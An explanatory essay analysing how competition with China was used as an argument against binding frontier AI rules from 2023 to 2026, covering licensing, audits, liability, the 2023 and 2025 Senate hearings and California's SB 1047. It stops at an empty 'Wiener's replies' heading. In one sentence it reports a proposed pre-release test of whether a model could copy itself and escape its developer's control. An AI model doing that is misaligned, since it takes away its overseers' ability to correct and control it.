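# Competition with China as an argument against binding frontier AI rules, 2023 to 2026

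## What is the argument, and which kinds of rules was it used against?

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have debated how to regulate frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Laws often define these models by the computing power used to train them. The China argument, a recurring objection in both places, is that binding rules on domestic AI developers would cede leadership in AI to China. A binding rule is a legal duty enforced by penalties or court orders, unlike a voluntary commitment, which a company can drop.

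Companies, investors and politicians of both American parties have used the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many examples. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate commerce committee, wrote in 2025 that America would beat China if it could "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, wanted some regulation but also warned in June 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead".

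The argument was used against other rules before any frontier-model bill existed, though it could still be right about those bills. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traced it through earlier fights over antitrust and privacy. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing in 2018 included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members include Google and Amazon objected that one antitrust bill would restrict mergers by American firms without restricting foreign rivals.

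### The four premises

People usually state the China argument in one breath. It has four premises:

1. Slowdown: the rule slows domestic developers.
2. Asymmetry: Chinese developers are not slowed as much.
3. Size: the difference is large compared with the existing lead.
4. Stakes: losing that ground is worse than the harm the rule prevents.

Let L be the American lead in months, h the months by which the rule delays American developers, and c the months that Chinese developers lose over the same period, to their own rules or to this one. The lead afterwards is L − (h − c), so it shrinks only if h is greater than c. If h is zero, the lead cannot shrink, and it grows if Chinese developers lose any time. If h and c are both three months, the lead is unchanged. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, denied that regulation would slow China. "China is not busy stopping things because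 of regulation," he said in an interview quoted in 2023 by Navigating AI Risks, a newsletter on AI governance.

Suppose that h is three and c is one, so that the rule shortens the lead by two months. A twelve-month lead would shrink to ten months, but a two-month lead would disappear. So nobody can tell whether the rule "cedes leadership" without knowing L, the lead before the rule takes effect.

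A government should pass a rule that erases its country's lead over China if the rule prevents a disaster worse than anything that would follow from China catching up. Someone who accepts the slowdown, asymmetry and size premises but rejects the stakes premise has therefore agreed only that the rule has a large downside.

A speaker can try to do without the size premise by holding that every month counts, however long the lead. Abiri, who rejects the argument, summarizes it as the claim that "every month of additional speed is worth more to national security" than any reduction in risk that early oversight could bring. On that view, losing two months of a twelve-month lead is reason enough to drop the rule. But the argument now concludes that the rule would shorten the lead rather than end it, and it depends almost entirely on the stakes premise, which must hold for small losses as well as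 for defeat.

Others have divided the argument differently. Navigating AI Risks used two questions: how regulation affects innovation, and whether the American lead is large enough to absorb the effect. Abiri uses three assumptions: that a burst of speed can become a lasting lead, that rules cause delays long enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment removes. Neither treats the burden on Chinese developers as a separate premise. It should be one, because a rule can slow American developers and raise their costs without changing the gap if Chinese developers face a similar burden.

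### Five variants

Speakers tend to defend one of the four premises and assume the other three. The version of the argument they choose shows which one they are defending.

The simplest use of the argument is to delay a measure. On 21 May 2026 Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on vetting powerful AI systems, hours before the ceremony. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) reports that he told reporters he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that he added that the order "could have been a blocker". This version of the argument rests on the slowdown premise. It also needs the size premise, because a delay of some weeks matters only if the lead is short. The argument held up the order for twelve days, although the order would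 have bound no developer. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the draft described its review of models as voluntary and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Another complaint is that the rule will bind only domestic firms. OpenAI (2025) sent the White House proposals for the AI Action Plan in March 2025, and TechTarget quoted the company's wish to neutralize the benefit to China from "American AI companies having to comply with overly burdensome state laws". This complaint depends on the asymmetry premise. An American regulator can fine a company in San Francisco but has much less power over one in Hangzhou that keeps its staff and assets in China and posts its models online for anyone to download. The complaint is weaker against rules on selling or using AI in the home market, since a Chinese firm that wants American customers must comply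 with them too.

Some warn that rules will drive developers abroad. This argument also rests on the slowdown premise, read broadly, because the country loses the work when the developer leaves. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might leave the European Union if its rules proved too onerous. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", a line Abiri quotes, but it was writing about a shortage of electricity, so the line is poor evidence about safety rules. It is also hard to see what China gains if a laboratory moves from California to London, even though California loses the laboratory.

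Another feared loss is leadership in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall such a model or monitor how others use it, so liability for later misuse may persuade it to stop publishing. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* described that state's 2024 safety bill as a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". The argument about China also assumes that Chinese developers will keep publishing and that programmers worldwide will build on their models instead. This is the asymmetry premise again. The size premise here concerns a lead in share of users, which a country could lose while still having the best model.

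In the last variant, the slowdown comes from the number of state laws and the conflicts between them, so even fifty mild laws could cause it. Google asked for federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, to end what it called a "chaotic patchwork", according to TechTarget. This is an argument for a single national rule, and people who want binding rules can make it too. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, which hit California hardest, as The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported. Six months later, one Republican and one Democratic House member drafted a bill to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would also place federal duties on frontier developers, which Future of Privacy Forum's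 *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws.

### Four kinds of rule

"Regulation" covers rules with very different costs, which a fictional company can illustrate. Larkspur, in California, has revenue of $6 billion a year and has spent $12 billion on AI development in three years. It plans to release a new model on 1 March and expects the model to bring in another $1.5 billion a year. Its costs are also fictional, but some of the duties below come from a real bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026. Larkspur would face the bill's heaviest duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists these as applying to developers that have revenue above $5 billion, have spent at least $10 billion on development, and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

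A transparency duty requires a developer to publish safety policies, disclose test results or report incidents, but not to get approval for a release. The FRONTIER Act would require Larkspur to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks and protects its model's parameters from theft, publish a report on each new model by the day of deployment, and tell the government about critical safety incidents. If this takes ten people at $500,000 each, it would cost $5 million a year, less than 0.1 per cent of revenue, and the release would stay on 1 March as long as the paperwork is ready. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million. The bill would also require Larkspur to comply with its own framework, so even a promise it made carelessly there would become legally binding.

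In a third-party audit, an outside body checks whether the developer follows its safety policy or the law. Larkspur would face one every year. As a company in the top tier, it would also have to retain a licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records at any time, to judge whether its precautions were adequate. Suppose the two together cost $20 million a year in fees and staff time. Neither the auditor nor the verifier has to approve the release, so the 1 March date still holds. The legal risk grows, however, because adequacy is a matter of judgement. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and Larkspur and its verifier may disagree about that in good faith. Navigating AI Risks expected mandatory audits and reporting to have "a minimal impact on the pace of research and development". It gave no figures, but Larkspur's unchanged release date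 is consistent with that expectation.

Liability is legal responsibility to pay damages or penalties when a model causes harm or a developer breaches a duty of care. It costs Larkspur nothing on 1 March, though the company may have to pay later. If Larkspur sees one chance in a thousand each year of a $2 billion judgment, its expected cost is $2 million a year, less than it spends on transparency staff. That average is misleading because a start-up with revenue of $60 million could not survive such a judgment, though Larkspur could. Neither company can know beforehand what a court will count as reasonable care, so a cautious one may test for another month or keep its model's parameters to itself. Because any delay is the company's own choice, it is hard to measure and easy for both sides of a debate to exaggerate.

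Licensing is the only one of the four that delays developers by design, because they need government approval before they train or release a model. No American frontier rule provides an actual waiting time, but the periods considered for Trump's voluntary order suggest a range. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer passed it to other trusted partners. Some in industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. If a licensing office took 14, 30 or 90 days to review Larkspur's finished model, the release would slip to 15 March, 31 March or 30 May, delaying about $58 million, $123 million or $370 million in revenue. A licensing office can also refuse approval, which would leave the model without a release date.

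A 90-day wait before release does not necessarily shorten Larkspur's lead by 90 days. Its researchers can train the next model while the last one waits, so each release arrives 90 days late but the delay does not build up from model to model. A rule that took five per cent of the researchers' time would delay their work by less than three weeks in the first year, but the delay would grow every year after that.

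The signed order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates no such office, and section 3(c) gives no authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The FRONTIER Act has a similar-looking emergency power, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 on a final one, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Unlike a licensing rule, this power would let Larkspur go ahead unless an official intervened.

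### Main episodes, May 2023 to December 2026

- 16 May 2023: Altman proposed a federal licensing agency for the most capable models to a Senate subcommittee.
- 21 June 2023: Schumer launched his framework for AI legislation with a warning about China.
- 25 July 2023: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told senators that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government.
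- 6 August 2024: the National Venture Capital Association warned in NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that the bill could "undermine America's global leadership in AI".
- 19 August 2024: House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the speaker of California's assembly that the amended SB 1047 still had substantial problems.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
- 23 January 2025: Trump, having revoked Biden's order, made American "global AI dominance" official policy.
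- 11 February 2025: Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.
- 13 March 2025: OpenAI and Google asked the White House for relief from state AI laws.
- 22 May 2025: the House passed a moratorium, a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.
- 1 July 2025: the Senate struck out the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a law built on transparency duties.
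- 19 November 2025: the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the EU's AI Act.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signed his order against state AI laws.
- 21 May 2026: Trump called off the order on frontier models, citing the lead over China.
- 2 June 2026: he signed a version with a shorter review window.
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act.
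- 23 July 2026: they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, as announced in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).
- 3 November 2026: Democrats won both chambers of Congress.
- December 2026: Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought a federal standard possible under the new Congress but expected the patchwork of state laws to survive.

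## How did federal talk of licensing give way to talk of a race with China?

Sam Altman proposed a federal licence for AI at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman suggested in his opening statement that the government combine licensing with testing for models "above a threshold of capabilities".

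John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses for two or three rules in plain English. Altman said he would create an agency to license the most capable systems and revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Outside experts would audit the results.

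Altman did not think the models of the day needed a licence. He told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that the scheme was meant for when AI approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which models it would cover, Altman said a threshold of computing power would be the easiest test, but he preferred a list of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents.

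Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who wanted an agency, then asked what could go wrong with one. Altman said it might slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He also said it might crush small companies, so he wanted the regulatory pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. His first answer contained two premises of the China argument, that regulation would slow American companies and that it would not slow China equally. But he treated them as reasons to keep the licensing requirement narrow, and he continued to support it.

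Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them". O'Brien's (2023) report on the session used the same verb in its headline, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Welch, Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham as supporters of a federal AI agency. Graham compared the licence to the one a company needs before building a nuclear power plant.

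The objections that day had little to do with China. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, enforced by existing regulators. Hawley expected the companies to capture any new agency and preferred to let injured people sue. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favoured safety reviews like those for new drugs, also worried about capture. Graham raised China to say that international controls would fail without it. Blumenthal called the threats from adversaries urgent but put off discussing them. He returned to them when discussing an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He opposed "a flat stop sign" but still wanted safeguards.

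Altman also said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. That is about twice as long as the 90-day review in the May 2026 draft of Trump's order. A licensing office that worked alongside OpenAI's own testers for 90 days might not have delayed GPT-4. It would have delayed a developer that tested for only two weeks, so the delay from licensing depends partly on how much testing the developer already does.

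### Licensing proposals in Congress

In September 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal combined their two approaches in a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and people harmed by AI could sue. The framework also included export controls to keep advanced AI technology from China, so the senators evidently saw no conflict between licensing American developers and competing with Chinese ones.

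The framework was a short outline, and the senators never turned all of it into a bill. They had already introduced one part of it as a bill, which would deny AI companies the immunity that online platforms have for what their users post. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass that bill without a vote, but Ted Cruz objected, which was enough to stop it. Graham had meanwhile joined the Democrat Elizabeth Warren in a bill to license the largest online platforms, and that bill never reached a vote either.

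In April 2024 a group led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, proposed a narrower licence. Developers of the largest models would need one before release, and the government would check only whether they had enough safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. That December the group introduced a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

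Licensing stalled while Joe Biden was president and Democrats ran the Senate. In May 2024 Chuck Schumer and three colleagues published a plan for AI legislation that recommended spending $32 billion a year on research and did not propose a licensing agency. It is hard to say how much the China argument contributed to this, because Congress passes few technology laws and had failed for years to agree on a privacy law that most of its members said they wanted.

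### The 2023 reply

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published the best-known answer to the China argument in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023. Toner worked at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and sat on OpenAI's board at the time. In its summary of the article, the centre calls the fear of losing the lead "overblown", because Chinese AI lagged and its language models relied heavily on American research and technology. The three writers also said that Chinese developers faced tighter rules at home than anything Congress was considering.

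China's lag was an argument against the size premise, and its domestic rules were an argument against the asymmetry premise. The remaining argument was that Chinese laboratories relied on American research. If they build on what American laboratories publish, a rule that delays the Americans also delays the Chinese, and the American lead shrinks by less than the delay. This holds only while the Chinese laboratories are behind. A laboratory that has caught up has less to copy and can use an American delay to move ahead.

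The gap has since changed. By May 2025, Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, was estimating that Chinese language models were perhaps two to six months behind. The article's argument about the size of the gap was sound for 2023, but applying it to a later year requires measuring the gap again.

### The turn in early 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the order's requirement to report safety tests. The order had never required a licence.

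Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed officials to find and undo any actions they had taken under Biden's order that conflicted with this policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days. The government then requested ideas, and OpenAI responded in March with its submission complaining about state laws. The order does not name China, and "dominance" could mean a lead over everyone, including Europe.

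Vice President JD Vance told a summit of governments and companies in Paris on 11 February that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He argued mostly that regulation would strangle a young industry, and his main target was Europe, though people often cite the speech as a statement of the China argument. He mentioned authoritarian states to warn other governments against buying their subsidized technology, a warning that would apply just as well if America licensed every model. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed.

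Vance also told his audience to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety rules, because the rules might benefit the company. He named none, but the description fit OpenAI, which had asked for such rules in 2023.

### The hearing of 8 May 2025

Two years after his first Senate appearance, Altman returned to testify before the Commerce Committee, chaired by Cruz. Cruz opened the hearing by saying that America "has to beat China" and had to choose between its own tradition of light regulation and Europe's "command and control policies" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, official transcript, 2025).

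His main question on licensing, a leading one, was how much it would harm America's chances of winning the race if it followed the EU into a "heavy handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. He also warned against uncompetitive rules on training data, obstacles to building data centres and making chips, and limits on products. Of these, perhaps only the limits on products have much to do with licensing.

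As a closer example, he told Schmitt that OpenAI's staff joked about announcing products that were "not available in the EU" because of the long process before a model could be released there. He said users in such places might end up some months behind. But a late launch in Europe does not slow research in San Francisco. The EU's AI Act also did not directly cause the delays. It does not make developers of general-purpose models wait for approval, and its duties for those models began only in August 2025.

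Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, agreed with Altman. Smith said that approval requirements "would really slow innovation". He too had changed his position, since Microsoft had published a plan for AI rules in 2023 that included licences for the most capable models. Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, instead complained about friction from a patchwork of rules.

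Altman objected less to federal standards than to federal approval. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to set standards for AI. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." He thought industry should work out the standards first, and a government body could then adopt them. In written answers, he suggested a larger role for the institute, including developing better ways to measure what models can do and working to reconcile different countries' risk rules.

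When Cruz asked who was winning and how America could stay ahead, Altman listed infrastructure, a spirit of enterprise and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", among other things. If any delay disqualifies a rule, almost no licence would count as sensible, and even an audit might not. But Altman also told Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that self-regulation was not enough, and he accepted Amy Klobuchar's suggestion that rules should be based on risk. His position on outside testing had changed more than he acknowledged. In 2023 he had wanted to require independent audits, but when John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked in 2025 about evaluations "done voluntarily", Altman praised them without asking for more.

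Schatz probably made the most telling remark of the day when he said he did not think anybody "even on this side of the dais", meaning the Democrats, was proposing European-style approval. Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican who had worked with Romney on the licensing plan a year earlier, used his time to ask about privacy, cyberattacks and rural broadband.

### What they said of China

Everyone who put a figure on the American lead over China gave a small one. Schmitt estimated two to six months for language models and perhaps a couple of years for chips. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said the lead had shrunk to about six months. Altman thought American models were the best in the world, but "not a huge amount of time" ahead. Su said China was catching up in chips because "there are multiple ways to do things" without the best ones. Smith said the race was close and would probably stay close.

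A 90-day approval process would shorten a six-month US lead by less than half, since research continues during the wait. Still, the short estimates of the lead make it far more plausible than it was in 2023 that such a delay would be large enough to matter.

The witnesses also named other causes of delay. Smith said that the worst delay in building American data centres was a federal wetlands permit, which often took 18 to 24 months, compared with six to nine for state and local permits. When Tim Sheehy of Montana asked the witnesses what they needed in five words or less, Smith began with "More electricians", Intrator wanted it to be easier "to build large things", and Altman asked for a supply chain and sensible policy. In the questioning, no witness named an American AI safety rule that had already delayed a company, and their complaints about such rules concerned bills that might pass.

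Smith defined the race differently from the senators who measured it in months. He said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts, since 78 per cent of people live in neither America nor China. By that measure, rules could help America as well as hurt it. He said that other countries would use American AI only if they could trust it, and that America could not shape rules abroad if it had none of its own. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, called this "eminently reasonable".

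Democrats also talked of winning, but they drew different conclusions. Cantwell wanted alliances and standards so that America would not face "another Huawei", the Chinese company whose telecoms equipment spread before Washington objected to it. Tammy Duckworth of Illinois warned that the administration's planned cuts to research would do lasting harm that America's enemies could only dream of. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico said the cuts would destroy the country's competitive advantage. By 2025 almost everyone in the room accepted that there was a race, but they disagreed about what would cause America to lose it.

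### Why the turn happened

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released a strong open-weight reasoning model on 20 January 2025. Its app soon passed ChatGPT in downloads, and American technology shares fell sharply. The release is a poor explanation for the end of licensing, which had stalled months before. It does not explain why Trump repealed Biden's order either, since he did so the same day and his party's platform had promised it the previous July. When Cruz asked how much DeepSeek mattered, Altman said, "Not a huge deal." Su and Smith put it somewhere in between. Intrator, whose answer seems the best, called it "a starting gun" for people who had not been paying attention. Senators making the China argument could now point to an app that their constituents had on their phones.

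The change of administration explains more of the shift. The new administration ended the reporting duty, and the Republican victory in the Senate made Cruz committee chair, which let him choose the questions. A company that wanted permits, chips and friendly trade policy had good reason to agree with him. Altman had stood beside Trump in January 2025 to announce Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. But the election does not explain the Democrats' silence on licensing, or Altman's shift in emphasis, which began earlier. In the *Washington Post* in July 2024, he described the future of AI as a contest between democratic and authoritarian versions, and he used nearly the same words in his written testimony in 2025.

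Commercial interest could explain the change in OpenAI's position, but it could also explain the position OpenAI started from, which perhaps makes it a less convincing explanation of the change. In 2023 a licence might have protected a leading company from newcomers, as Marcus and Blumenthal both warned. By 2025 the leading company had more to lose from waiting. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI was so short of chips that "the less people use our products, the better". At the second he reported more than 500 million weekly users and said that America had to win with products, admitting that he was "talking my book a little bit". His warning in May 2023 about leaving the EU showed that his enthusiasm for rules already had limits.

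Altman gave Schatz a different reason, saying that he had grown more afraid of regulation going too far "as I have learned more about how the world works". Two years of dealing with regulators might well have changed his mind, but he did not say what he had learned. In 2023 he had wanted the licence for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which he thought might be a long way off. But his written statement in 2025 said that OpenAI was now confident of reaching it before Trump left office. By his original reasoning, the need for a licence had become more urgent, and he did not explain why the danger from China now outweighed it.

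Self-interest and politics therefore seem to explain the companies' turn better, though DeepSeek seems to have helped them persuade their audience. Congress is a separate case because it had let licensing drop before 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal still introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in federal safety tests before release, but it has not become law.

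## How was the argument used against California's SB 1047?

While Congress let licensing drop, California's legislature took up a bill on frontier models that did not require licenses. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. In a letter dated 11 August 2024 (Safe Secure AI, 2024), he called licensing "overly invasive" and pointed out that Sam Altman had recommended it. Opponents still warned that the bill would endanger America's lead in AI, though only a few of them named China.

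### What the bill required

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the computing power cost over $100 million. It also applied to large-scale fine-tuning of such a model (further training on additional data) if that cost more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year from 2027, but the dollar amounts could rise only with inflation.

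Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy.

Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. A senior executive would have to send the attorney general an annual compliance statement, and the developer would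 have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not silence or punish employees who took their concerns to the state.

Larkspur, the fictional company from earlier, would not have needed permission to release its model on 1 March. Its first compliance statement would have been due within 30 days of the release. But if its own tests had shown an unreasonable risk, it would have had to withhold the model. If it had decided to release the model, a court might later have disagreed with that decision.

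The attorney general could sue for up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for a later one. If Larkspur had used $500 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $50 million and then $150 million. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages, or ask a court to stop a violation before it did any harm. The bill also included transparency duties and an audit, but its opponents worried most about the liability.

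### What the August amendments removed

The July version of the bill was harsher. It would have required executives to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write safety guidance, and let the state seek large penalties when nobody had been harmed. In a letter on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) asked the Assembly's appropriations committee to remove all three provisions. It also objected to rules on pricing computing power and to court orders to delete a model.

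The committee adopted many of these changes in mid-August. According to Pluribus News, the amendments removed the criminal penalties for perjury, dropped the new agency, and limited civil penalties to cases of harm or a threat to public safety. The final text also has no pricing rule and does not list deletion as a remedy. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, replacing the earlier standard of "reasonable assurance".

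Some of the agency's work went to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models and to the state's Government Operations Agency, which would write binding rules for auditors. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That was only roughly right, because the bill still allowed court orders, and penalties for an imminent threat. The bill also kept the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted extended to 15 days, and still required cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

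### The opposition letters

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote to Wiener on 2 August, before the amendments. NVCA (2024), the venture capital association, wrote to the appropriations committee on 6 August. Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, sent a letter on 7 August and a second on 19 August with Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

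OpenAI (2024) wrote on 21 August and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) on 22 August. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, followed on 23 August with a leaflet for legislators, *Floor Alert* (2024). The coalition letter hosted by the R Street Institute was about an earlier version of the bill.

| Letter | Space given to China | Objection it was tied to | Evidence about foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
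| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | Two passages in 14 pages | New burdens in general; duties on developers who have sold nothing | One newspaper article; two executive orders |
| NVCA, 6 August | None, but "other states or nations" | Compliance costs for start-ups | None |
| House Science Committee Democrats, 7 August | None, but "U.S. competitiveness" | Liability and shutdown duties for open-weight models | None |
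| House Science Committee Democrats, 19 August | Two sentences | No particular provision | None |
| OpenAI, 21 August | One sentence | Rules set by states | None |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 22 August | None | Duties on open-source developers; duplication of federal work | None |
| CalChamber, 23 August | None, but "other countries" | Regulating the technology itself | None |
| R Street Institute coalition | None, but "America's global leadership" | The bill as a whole | None |

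Andreessen Horowitz made the fullest use of the China argument. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models, which made this "the worst time" for new burdens. He cited a *New York Times* article from eight days earlier, "China Is Closing the A.I. Gap With the United States". Such an article can support the premise that the American lead is small, but not the premise that regulation would slow American developers. Ramaswamy described many costs, from lawyers to penalties, but did not estimate how long any of them would delay an American developer.

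Andreessen Horowitz also warned that SB 1047 could drive developers to "other states and countries", including China, because its duties applied to developers even if they never sold a model. To show that China was a danger, the firm cited two executive orders, one on access to Americans' data and one on Chinese apps. The orders show that Washington distrusted China, but they are not evidence that an American laboratory would move there. Such a move seems far-fetched for a company that wants lighter rules and the best American chips.

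The firm had better evidence that companies respond to regulation. Apple and Meta had just announced that they would keep some AI products out of the European Union. But neither company was moving its developers. The headline that the firm cited for Apple also gave Europe's "big tech law" as the reason, and that law is separate from the AI Act.

Most of the firm's 14 pages were about issues other than competition with China. The firm objected to civil liability, the threat of prosecution for perjury, and a shutdown duty that it thought covered models outside the developer's control. The amendments removed the perjury clause, and the final text required a shutdown only of models "controlled by a developer".

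The firm's claim that the bill would soon cover many start-ups was weaker. The firm counted three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and expected the number to triple within a year. But those models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, were trained from scratch, and the bill used that threshold only for fine-tuning a model it already covered. The bill covered a model trained from scratch only if the training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

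OpenAI used competition with China to argue for federal rather than state regulation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that "a clear federal framework" would help America keep its advantage over "countries like China". He wanted federal agencies, which have specialists in weapons and intelligence, to handle the risks that SB 1047 assigned to California's attorney general and a new state board. This argument would not count against a federal law with the same duties. Kwon had also praised the bill's focus on developing and deploying frontier systems safely. He separately warned that engineers would leave California, based on a letter from Lofgren that gave Meta's decision in Europe as the example.

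Lofgren and Eshoo raised China only at the end of their letter. They wrote that America led but that its lead was "by no means guaranteed" and "great care must be taken" to avoid damaging innovation. That is hard to dispute, and it would apply to any rule. Their main objections were that the science of AI safety was too immature for such a law and that liability would push developers to stop releasing open-weight models. House Science Committee Democrats also welcomed the bill's public reporting (which they called "a positive change"), its protection for whistleblowers, and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for research.

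The two representatives also noted that California could not stop a developer from publishing a model in another state, and that Californians could download it from there. They meant that the bill would do little for safety. If they were right, the bill would also do little harm to America's position in open-weight models, because the developer would still be American.

Other opponents conflated California's interests with America's. NVCA reported that more than 4,200 AI start-ups in the state had raised $159 billion since 2020, and warned that even slight migration could hurt a state budget that relied heavily on capital gains taxes. The R Street Institute coalition also warned about start-ups moving "to other states". A start-up that moves to Austin costs California some tax revenue but doesn't change the American lead over China, and neither letter gave an example of a start-up moving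 abroad.

The letters from Andreessen Horowitz and NVCA share a passage near the top, word for word, including the warning about America's global leadership. Counting them separately would therefore overstate how many people had thought about foreign competition. NVCA also attacked a test of whether a model had a "hazardous capability". That test apparently came from an older draft of the bill, since Andreessen Horowitz had quoted a different one four days earlier.

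NVCA and CalChamber also argued that by holding back Californian developers, the bill could deprive the state of technology that would protect it from dangerous models built elsewhere. This argument deserved more attention than it got. It bears on the stakes premise because, if it is right, the rule itself is a source of danger. It has some force in cybersecurity, where a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and a developer worried about liability might not release it. But the bill would not have stopped a developer from releasing a defensive model unless the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. CalChamber exaggerated the risk of liability when it compared developers to engine makers who would be "automatically liable" for someone else's dangerous car. Under the final text, liability depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

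None of the opponents who cited China gave SB 1047 credit for requiring developers to protect their models from "advanced persistent threats", which the bill defined as skilled, well-resourced adversaries who might break into a network to steal information. China's intelligence services are an obvious example. If they stole a model, the US could immediately lose months of its lead, so this requirement might have helped to preserve that lead. Andreessen Horowitz mentioned the requirement only in a list of expensive obligations.

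### Wiener's replies

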